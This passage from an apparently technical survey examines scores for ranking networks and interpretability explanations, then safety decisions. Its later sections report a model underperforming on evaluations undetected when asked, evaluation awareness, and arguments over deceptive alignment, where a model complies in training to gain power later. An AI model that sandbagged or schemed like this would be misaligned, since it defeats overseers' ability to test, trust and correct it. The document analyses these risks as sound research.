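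In an experiment on MNIST digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of various widths to the same reconstruction error and calculated each one's description length. An SAE of intermediate width had the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower SAEs had many active features resembling small fragments, while the widest and sparsest had features resembling whole digits from the data.

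Description length can also discourage feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. An SAE can use one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The table gives the average number of bits needed to specify which features are present when each is coded separately.

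| How often both are present | L₀, two features | L₀, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

L₀ favors splitting in both rows. Description length favors it only when A and B occur together clearly more often than chance, which in this example means more than about 2.5% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later wrote that description length had solved the problems of unwanted splitting, choice of width and uniqueness for SAEs. The evidence in the 2024 paper is a calculation like this one and one experiment on digits, which is too limited to support that conclusion.

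The selection procedure fixes the largest acceptable error in advance and picks the SAE that uses the fewest bits among those that meet it, so it doesn't have to convert error into bits. The analyst still has to choose that limit. A complete code would remove this choice by also encoding the SAE's reconstruction errors. If those errors are roughly Gaussian and encoded at fine precision, halving the squared error saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits per token in GPT-2. An SAE that halved the squared error could therefore use up to 384 more bits per token to encode its features without lengthening the total code.

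If such a total included the dictionary, it would be a full description length, and so comparable to a free energy. But it would be the free energy of a model of the activations, where a feature can save many bits and have little effect on the network's output, or barely reduce the reconstruction error and still be crucial to that output.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition explains the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's weights as a sum of C components and look for a sum in which each input needs only a few simple ones. They measure simplicity by rank, the number of independent directions a weight matrix acts on. The description length for one input x is

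$$\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\left(\log_2 C + \alpha\,\mathrm{rank}_c\right),$$

where rank_c is the total rank of component c over all the weight matrices. Naming an active component takes log₂ C bits, and α is the cost of each unit of rank.

The analyst chooses α, which determines how finely the method divides the network. At α = 0 the shortest description is a single component containing the whole network, and for very large α every component has rank one. Ranks and counts do not change smoothly, so Braun and colleagues trained on smooth substitutes instead of minimizing this expression directly. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models with a small error.

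Fit must also be defined carefully here. An analyst could invent a separate component for each input that reproduces the network's output on that input alone, then add one more component so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one component, but the result would again be a lookup table. The methods exclude it by requiring that the components unused on an input can be removed partly or fully, in any combination, without changing the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests this with random removals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals.

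Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. With only those pieces active, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which was the original model's loss about 12% of the way through training.

The decomposition is also fragile. When an adversary chose how to remove supposedly unimportant pieces, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is the wrong aim, because an adversary can add up many small, harmless interactions, but they do not know how much robustness is enough. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale",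 but even in this small model, the claim about which pieces are unimportant holds only under fairly mild tests.

Comparisons with other methods also depend on the test. Transcoders replace a network's MLP layers with sparse approximations. When they were trained in the usual way, to match each layer separately, the weight decomposition had the better trade-off between loss and sparsity under three ways of counting active parts. Transcoders trained to match the final output, with 16 active features per layer, raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the decomposition. But when each layer also received the errors of earlier layers, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by about 3, while the decomposition's result hardly changed.

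One part of the penalty can be derived much like BIC's. Suppose an error of size δ in a piece raises the divergence in proportion to δᵐ on every input that uses the piece. To keep the total below a fixed limit over s uses, each of the piece's weights needs about (1/m) log₂ s bits of precision. For a quadratic loss, m = 2 and the penalty per weight is ½ log₂ s, which is BIC's penalty with the number of uses in place of n. For a fourth-power rise, m = 4 and the penalty is ¼ log₂ s, where the ¼ matches what such a direction adds to the learning coefficient.

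However, BIC adds this penalty once per parameter for the whole data set, while the decomposition adds it every time a piece is used. A piece used 1,000 times therefore has a penalty of about 9,970, while two pieces each used 500 times have a total penalty of about 8,970. The lower total for two pieces encourages the method to separate unrelated mechanisms that share a piece, as intended. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the form of the penalty largely by experiment.

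They also tuned the overall weighting of fit against description length. They give each of their two measures of misfit a weight of 0.5, the number of active pieces a weight of 0.0002 (the sparsity weight), and the frequency penalty a weight of 0.0001. If the sparsity weight is too high, the decomposition stops reproducing the network, and if it is too low, too many pieces are active at once. Grouping the pieces into larger components requires another choice of α, which they did not tune carefully. With 10,000 equally common pieces and α = 1, their formula merges two pieces if each is active in at least 13% of the cases where the other is. With α = 10, the threshold is 60%.

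These scores measure the length of a description of the mechanism and do not estimate free energy. Identifying the 205 active pieces at one position takes more than 1,400 bits, whereas transmitting the next token using the model's own predictions takes about four, so no efficient code for the outputs would include such a description. Bushnaq and colleagues call even this length a proxy, because a short list of weights can still perform a complicated computation. In Pythia-1B, the value of a component's LLC depended heavily on the sampler settings, which weakens the case for using it instead.

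### Compact proofs

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation was that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

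Each proof is a computation on the weights whose result can never exceed the true accuracy. Where the explanation says nothing about part of the network, the proof assumes the worst possible behavior. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these:

| What the proof uses | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
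|---|---|---|
| Nothing: runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simple approximations to two matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |

Shorter proofs used more of the explanation and gave weaker guarantees. At a fixed length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the explanation was more accurate. One group of strategies treats the attention scores as depending on a single direction. Across the 151 networks, these strategies gave tighter bounds when that approximation was more accurate, although its accuracy explained only 41% of the variation for the strategy with the clearest trend.

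To compare two explanations, an analyst can turn each into a proof and see which gives the better bound for the same number of operations. If one gives a tighter bound and the other a shorter proof, the method can't rank them, because it has no rule for trading tightness against length. The result also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. For example, the third and fourth rows use the same explanation and about the same number of operations, but a better way of combining worst cases doubles the guarantee.

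The proof bound is the only score in this section that directly describes predictive performance. It is a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy over a specified set of inputs, and unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, it has no probability of failure. But it is a poor estimate of accuracy. Running one of these networks on 10,000 random inputs would measure its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, while the 34-million-operation proof guarantees only that the error rate is at most 4.7%. For now, compact proofs are more useful for grading explanations than for measuring a network's performance.

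The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger networks is that small errors accumulate. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and a simple approximation to their product is very accurate. But if the proof approximates each matrix separately, it must assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy guarantee worthless. More layers would let the errors accumulate further.

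Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that no one knew how to obtain informative bounds for much larger models. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior, which would make longer chains of computation manageable but give up the guarantee.

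## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

A score can select one explanation of a network only if competing explanations get different scores. Explanations, like a neural network's parameters, can be non-identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted standards. They found that even a tiny network can have thousands of incompatible explanations with perfect scores.

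### Every explanation of a small XOR network

The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it. The network was small enough that they could list every circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 made no errors.

They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could be computing. An interpretation passed if every neuron's gate was consistent with its activations and with the gates of the neurons that feed into it. On average, 536 interpretations passed per circuit, for a total of about 45,500.

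Another approach starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The output should then change as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways of locating them in the network, including at least one for each.

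One circuit in another of their XOR networks had 24 valid interpretations. One neuron's activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one input was 1, and lowest when both were. The neuron is a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are 1) if the threshold is between the lower two levels, and a NOR gate (on only when both inputs are 0) if it is between the upper two. A second neuron could be read in the same two ways, and later neurons added more choices. Some of the interpretations therefore come from treating neurons with three activation levels as two-valued gates. Describing such a neuron as counting the inputs that are 1 would merge some interpretations, but it would not reduce the number of circuits.

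As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians exclude networks with no valid explanation, and the circuit figures are undercounts because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

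Harder tasks had fewer explanations, with the count falling for each extra gate a network had to compute at once, up to four gates. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a perfect score on it is a weak test, and we can't extrapolate these counts to language models.

### A preregistered study of GPT-2 small

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would reach the same conclusion about a language model. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

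An analyst searching for a circuit must choose how to score edges, what to substitute for the activations of removed edges, how to measure faithfulness, how much faithfulness to require, and which prompts to use. Mahale took every option from published work and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. Excluding one search objective whose code crashed left 15,840 combinations of options. Only 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the faithfulness threshold. The failure rate was 0.3% for one faithfulness metric and 78% for another, so a single metric accounts for 52% of the usable results.

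A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads through the network. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim, found in 41.1% of settings, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers produces the behavior. The second most common, found in 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers produces it.

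Circuit size accounts for much of this conflict. Circuits with 10 edges and circuits with 10,000 edges together made up 60% of the usable results. About three quarters of the sparse circuits led to a late-layer claim, while 84% of the distributed ones led to an early-layer claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the claims still differed in 27% of pairs. The rate for random circuits was 42%, so the search does find something about the network.

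Without the adjustment for size, random circuits looked more stable than discovered ones, with 68% of pairs in disagreement. This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component, so all such circuits lead to the same claim.

Circuit searches are also unstable on models other than GPT-2 small. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) also tested two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and found that resampling the prompts or changing the search settings produced very different circuits. One cause is that an edge's measured effect varies greatly between prompts, so its average over a small sample is noisy. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits differ.

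### The proposed filing rule

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a provider may use a circuit as evidence:

1. List every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the program that turns a circuit into a claim.
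3. Run all the settings and find the share that gives the most common claim.
4. Accept that claim at tolerance α only if its share is at least 1 − α.

At a tolerance of 20%, the loosest Mahale considered, 80% of the settings must agree. Agreement was 41% for the main claim about GPT-2 small, and only 73% even for the simplest statement for a person affected by a decision, which had two possible values.

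Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct. But claims can agree and still be wrong, and a provider could raise the agreement by listing fewer settings or making the claims vaguer. A program that assigned every circuit the same claim would always pass. Something close to this happened in the study, where the 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges all led to the same claim, but claims from random circuits of that size also agree perfectly with one another. The rule would be stronger if it required more agreement than random circuits produce.

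The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it.

### Interchangeable circuits in Pythia

Two months before Mahale's study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., June 2026) found that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The team studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from earlier in a sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should predict "D". For each model, they ran the same search algorithm three times on each of five prompt sets, which gave 75 circuits. Four sets used words from different frequency bands, and the fifth was a mixed control.

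Circuits from different bands overlapped by only 37% to 76%, depending on the model. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped only slightly more, at 39% to 80%.

To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started from the edges found in the circuits for all five conditions, then added the edges found for only one band. The accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. In models above 70 million parameters, edges shared by at least three conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges unique to one band recovered none on their own.

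The same tests can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two separate routes, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorized pairs. In the six networks where switching off components confirmed that the routes were separate, edges specific to one route did not help on the other. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement again found different circuits whose edges worked across bands.

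However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words reached 72% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found with rare words reached 92% on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

### How the two studies measured sameness

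| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing varied | Search settings | Frequency of the words in the prompts |
| Typical overlap between circuits | 4% | 37% to 76% |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, rising with size | 88% to 96% in models above 70 million parameters |
| Examples on which two circuits are both right or both wrong | 60% | 78% to 93% in the same models |
| Test of whether edges work in other conditions | None | Yes |

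Mahale concluded that the GPT-2 circuits were not versions of one mechanism, because they did not succeed on the same examples. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.015, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The Pythia circuits agreed more often, but they were also more accurate, and higher accuracy raises the agreement expected by chance. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of examples if both were 88% accurate, and on 92% if both were 96% accurate. These two figures span almost the whole range that Makou and colleagues observed, so the two studies' results may be consistent on this measure.

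A low kappa is also weak evidence of different mechanisms, because two incomplete copies of one mechanism can fail on different examples. The smallest GPT-2 circuits were right only 51% of the time, about as often as guessing between the two names, so they could hardly agree beyond chance. Mahale's random seeds also selected different prompts. If the comparison paired answers to different prompts, that alone would make kappa close to zero.

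The better evidence that Pythia uses one mechanism is that the edges found for one band also helped on the others. Interchange interventions by Makou and colleagues also showed that the network's internal states for rare and common words can replace each other in this task. Those interventions acted on the whole network, so they support a shared mechanism but do not compare the circuits directly.

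Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each study compared. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and required circuits to perform the task well, while Mahale changed the method and kept many circuits that performed it badly. A fairer test would take accurate GPT-2 circuits found with different settings and check whether adding the edges unique to one improves another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a related test, which estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first finding it.

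Mahale's result would matter for documentation even if the GPT-2 circuits turned out to be versions of one mechanism. Two providers could file opposite claims about early and late layers, and a regulator could not tell that both described the same computation.

### Alternative neuron groups and the model's confidence

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of small neuron groups in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on a simpler question, whose answer is Simba. The model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

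Copying 12 selected neurons changed the preferred answer in this way for 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question, while copying 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neuron in common, each of which could change the answer alone.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin between the two answers' scores before they were converted to probabilities. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for one model.

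The pattern is partly arithmetic, because overturning a smaller margin takes fewer neurons. If the smallest successful subset has seven neurons, a group of 12 cannot contain two successful subsets that share no neurons. The experiment did not test neurons outside the selected 12, so a confident answer could still have alternatives there.

### Whether a complexity penalty breaks the ties

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can solve the problem, and ask why one extra node should be enough to rule out an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

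A description-length score distinguishes circuits of different sizes, but the difference may mean little. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 small that identified the indirect object perfectly. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96. At 15 bits per edge, the smaller circuit's description is almost 2,000 bits shorter. But circuit size varies between runs of the search, so another pair of runs could easily reverse the ranking.

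When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy on the task fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's edges remained. So the two circuits are not independent routes that each work within the full network. Either the few shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

Other evidence also suggests a common core. The circuits from 20 searches had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues reduced them to a three-edge circuit with 87% accuracy. Removing any one of the three edges from the full network had little effect, and they conclude that no component is indispensable. But removing all three from the circuits already found reduced average accuracy to 52%, and a search barred from using those edges found no circuit with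 more than 80% accuracy. They found accurate circuits without those edges only when they treated prompts with different name orders as separate tasks.

Even the strictest standard of simplicity can leave several circuits tied. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines four grades of minimal circuit. The weakest requires only that some component be necessary. A locally minimal circuit stops being faithful if it loses any one component, and a subset-minimal circuit stops being faithful if it loses any group of them. The strictest grade is cardinally minimal, which means that the network has no smaller faithful circuit.

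If a network has two identical units and either can produce the behaviour alone, each is a cardinally minimal circuit, one with the fewest possible units. Choosing one would mislead the analyst, who would expect the behaviour to disappear when that unit is removed. An intervention would show that both units belong in the explanation. A better test of fit therefore favours the circuit with both units, whereas a complexity penalty would favour a single unit.

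Penalties are still necessary to exclude trivial explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the function that translates between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, even networks with random weights matched the algorithms nearly perfectly. The translation functions also worked on unseen data, so a held-out test would not rule them out. Analysts therefore have to limit the function's complexity, but the paper gives no general rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler function.

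Another way to handle ties is to accept them, as statisticians do with rotations in factor analysis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends stating which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish and claiming only what they have in common. For the copying task in Pythia, this would support claims about the shared core, but not about edges found for only one band.

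### Explanations that only have to work

Some researchers reply that an explanation does not have to be unique, as long as it predicts the network's behavior and supports successful interventions. Méloux and colleagues compare this pragmatic view to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics are built on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, 45,500 interpretations of an XOR network are harmless if they all predict its behavior correctly.

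Joshi and colleagues accept that this can be a reasonable aim, but they want analysts to say when success should carry over to new conditions. If changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, the result is evidence only about the effect of that change on the tested prompts. The model may have other refusal mechanisms, and the change may not work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

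One of Yavuz's experiments shows how an explanation can pass several practical tests and still mislead. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals barely changed the margin, which showed that they supplied a nearly constant signal the model needed for every question. From the zeroing tests alone, an analyst might wrongly conclude that these neurons carry information about the particular city.

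The pragmatic standard therefore still requires demanding tests. The user has to choose between tied explanations only if they predict different results for a planned intervention, in which case a trial of the intervention can help break the tie.

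## What a safety decision requires of a ranking

Rankings of networks and explanations matter for safety when someone has to act on them. A developer may have to choose which checkpoint to release, judge whether a new model is safer than the last one, or decide whether to trust an explanation of a worrying behavior. A ranking has to meet four requirements before such a decision can rest on it:

1. It must measure the quantity that the decision depends on.
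2. Its error must be smaller than the differences that matter.
3. It must hold for inputs unlike the training data.
4. It must stay accurate when people, or a training process, optimize the score.

### The evidence developers use

Developers currently make these decisions mostly by testing behavior. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran alignment tests that could block the model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch, and none refers to a model selection criterion.

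Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that an automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues in part that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Any error in the earlier assessment carries over into this kind of comparison. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

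The model that ranks best on alignment can also pose the most risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Misaligned actions were rarer, but a more capable model can do more harm with each one. If failures become half as frequent and three times as harmful, expected harm rises by half.

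### A fault on one input in a million

A more basic problem is that the selection criteria measure an average over data, while a safety decision may depend on a few rare inputs. Suppose two networks make the same predictions, except that one has a fault that occurs on one input in a million. Each occurrence raises the log loss by 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the faulty network gives the correct output a probability about 22,000 times lower than the other network does.

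Over a million training examples, the fault adds 10 nats to the total loss on average. Each unit of the learning coefficient λ adds log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, to the free energy. If the faulty network's λ is lower by 1, its free energy is therefore 3.8 nats lower, which gives odds of about 45 to 1 in its favor.

The result for a particular data set depends on how many triggering inputs it happens to contain.

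| Triggering inputs among a million examples | Probability | Odds from the free energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1,000,000 to 1 for the faulty network |
| One | 37% | 45 to 1 for the faulty network |
| Two or more | 26% | At least 485 to 1 for the correct network |

So the faulty network wins in about three quarters of such data sets. Munn and Wei's inequality for checkpoints describes the same trade-off between loss and λ, and *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies that trade-off to alignment. In this example, the average losses differ by 0.00001. The preference for the faulty network reverses at about 1.4 million examples if the values of λ differ by 1, and at about 190 million if they differ by 100.

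More data helps only if it includes inputs that trigger the fault. If it never does, the two networks have the same training loss at every n, and the faulty network's advantage keeps growing, from 13.8 nats at a million examples to 20.7 at a billion. A deployed system could still encounter such inputs regularly. If one request in a million triggered the fault, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce 100 faults a day.

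AIC, WAIC and held-out loss avoid or weaken the preference for a small λ, but they have the same target problem. The networks' average losses differ by 0.00001 nats per input, which is the same size as the standard error of a held-out test on a million inputs. Counting failures directly is not much easier. If OpenAI's simulation had produced no flags in 54,000 tasks, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

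Log loss also does not measure harm. A fault adds 10 nats to the loss whether it misspells a word or deletes a database. An analyst who knows the trigger can correct for this by adding examples of it, since a thousand of them would add 10,000 nats to the faulty network's loss, but this does not help with triggers that nobody has thought of.

Scores for explanations can miss rare mechanisms in the same way. Suppose a description-length score for a sparse autoencoder includes the dictionary, and each feature's entry takes 5,376 bits (768 numbers at 7 bits each). A feature that saves 20 bits each time it is active must be active about 270 times to save as many bits as its entry takes. If it is active on one token in a million, leaving it out gives a better score until the data contain about 270 million tokens, even if that feature controls the behavior that worries the analyst.

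### Errors larger than the fault

Even with the right target, the estimates would have to be far more precise. Detecting a 10-nat difference at a million examples requires knowing the difference in λ to within about 0.7. For a network with λ = 1,000, that is an error of 0.07%, while the choice of sampler settings alone can change an estimate severalfold. WBIC's random error could have a standard deviation of up to 83 nats for the same network. Some of that error cancels when two networks share a data set, but not necessarily enough to detect a 10-nat difference.

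Singular learning theory adds a further error of unknown size. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the theory is exact for any fixed network once n is large enough, but that its errors at realistic n could be enormous because networks have so many dimensions. Some of these errors might grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

Behavioral comparisons can be precise enough when failures are fairly common. If one model received 100 flags and its successor 50 on the same number of tasks, the difference would be about four standard errors. If the counts were 10 and 5, the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily explain.

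### Unfamiliar inputs

The derivations of most criteria assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds also make this assumption, so their guarantee no longer holds when the source changes. In the benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, even synthetic changes to small photographs made the measures unreliable. The change is much larger when a language model gains new tools or starts running for days without supervision.

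Behavioral tests have this weakness too, but developers can reduce it by choosing new test inputs. For its fixed set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not helped generate Astra's training data. A selection criterion computed from the training set has no comparable check. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also named evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, as a limitation.

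Compact proofs meet this requirement best, but only for tiny networks and for inputs the analyst specified in advance. Circuits are a weaker basis for a decision, since different search settings can produce conflicting claims even on one familiar task.

### Optimizing the score

The network with the best score among many ranks first partly because the error in its score happens to be favorable, as with a reused validation set. If 100 networks were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 80 nats, the best score would be about 200 nats too good. Training a network directly to improve the score selects for favorable errors much more strongly than choosing from a list does.

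Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the LLC to choose changes to the training data that can influence which solution a network learns. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the LLC of each solution. The most influential examples were strings that were almost nested or almost equal in count. Changing how often such strings appeared shifted the share of trained networks that learned each algorithm.

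This is a promising way to steer training, but it weakens the LLC as an independent safety score. The same network can get a different LLC when the mix of data changes, so a developer could improve the score without making the network safer. Wang and Murfet also had to know which algorithm they wanted, because the LLC doesn't identify the safe one. Someone still has to test the trained networks on strings where the two algorithms behave differently.

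A capable model can also make a behavioral score unreliable. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers told it to try. Held-out tests therefore need protection from the model under test as well as from the developer.

### Whether simpler networks are safer

Most of the penalties favor simpler networks in some sense, but a simpler network can be more or less safe. In the grokking experiments, the simpler solution was the general rule, while the more complex one memorized the examples. In the rare-fault calculation, the simpler network is the faulty one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect alignment to resemble the rare-fault case, because following human values may require many exceptions and fine distinctions. A network that learns a shortcut can comply on most training inputs with fewer effective parameters. They add that pruning and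 rounding a network's weights, which trade accuracy for lower complexity, could make this problem worse.

Some researchers go further and argue that simplicity favors scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Evan Hubinger argues this in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assuming that training is demanding enough that any successful model fully understands what its trainers want. An aligned model and a schemer would then behave identically in training, so the outcome depends on which solutions training tends to find.

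Hubinger considers a training process that favors algorithms with short descriptions. Only a few goals make a model aligned, but almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to comply for now. The simplest schemer can therefore have a very simple goal. Its weights do not need to store the trainers' wishes as a goal, because it can work them out from its knowledge of the world whenever it runs. This makes the schemer slower but, he argues, no more complex. He also stresses that researchers poorly understand which algorithms real training processes favor.

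Carlsmith argues in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that the advantage may be very small. Both kinds of model need concepts such as honesty to do well in training, so the schemer saves only the extra parameters that turn a concept into a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer could save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. A schemer may also need extra parameters to reason about when to comply and when to defect. In the full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith finds the simplicity argument quite a bit less persuasive than the counting argument that many more goals lead to scheming than to alignment.

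If training behaves like Bayesian inference, the posterior odds between two models that fit equally well depend on the absolute difference in their complexity, not on that difference as a fraction of the model's capacity. A difference of 50 bits corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. This also makes the conclusion very fragile, because the odds would reverse if planning a deception took 100 more bits than behaving honestly. Nobody can currently estimate either model's complexity to within 100 bits, so the argument does not show which is simpler.

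In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject both arguments because the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong elsewhere, yet networks trained this way do generalize. A parallel simplicity argument would also wrongly predict overfitting, since an overfitted network could output a constant on every new input, which is simpler than adding correctly. Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their input, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously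 at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Critics in the comments reply that a counting argument should weight each solution by its simplicity. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings, so a weighted count predicts generalization and could still favor schemers. One commenter, who is skeptical of counting arguments, cites an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was meant to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. This result supports adding known triggers to the data, but doing so does not help with an ideal schemer, which would answer every training example correctly, including the added ones.

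None of these arguments uses a measured λ for either kind of model. A low λ is therefore evidence neither that a network is safe nor that it is scheming.

### The dispute over singular learning theory in alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers need a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure, and they propose singular learning theory as the main candidate. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, but two networks that perform equally well on those data can compute their answers differently and behave differently in new situations. The underlying difficulty, Watanabe writes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024), is that the parameters of a singular model have no unique role, so inspecting them cannot show whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

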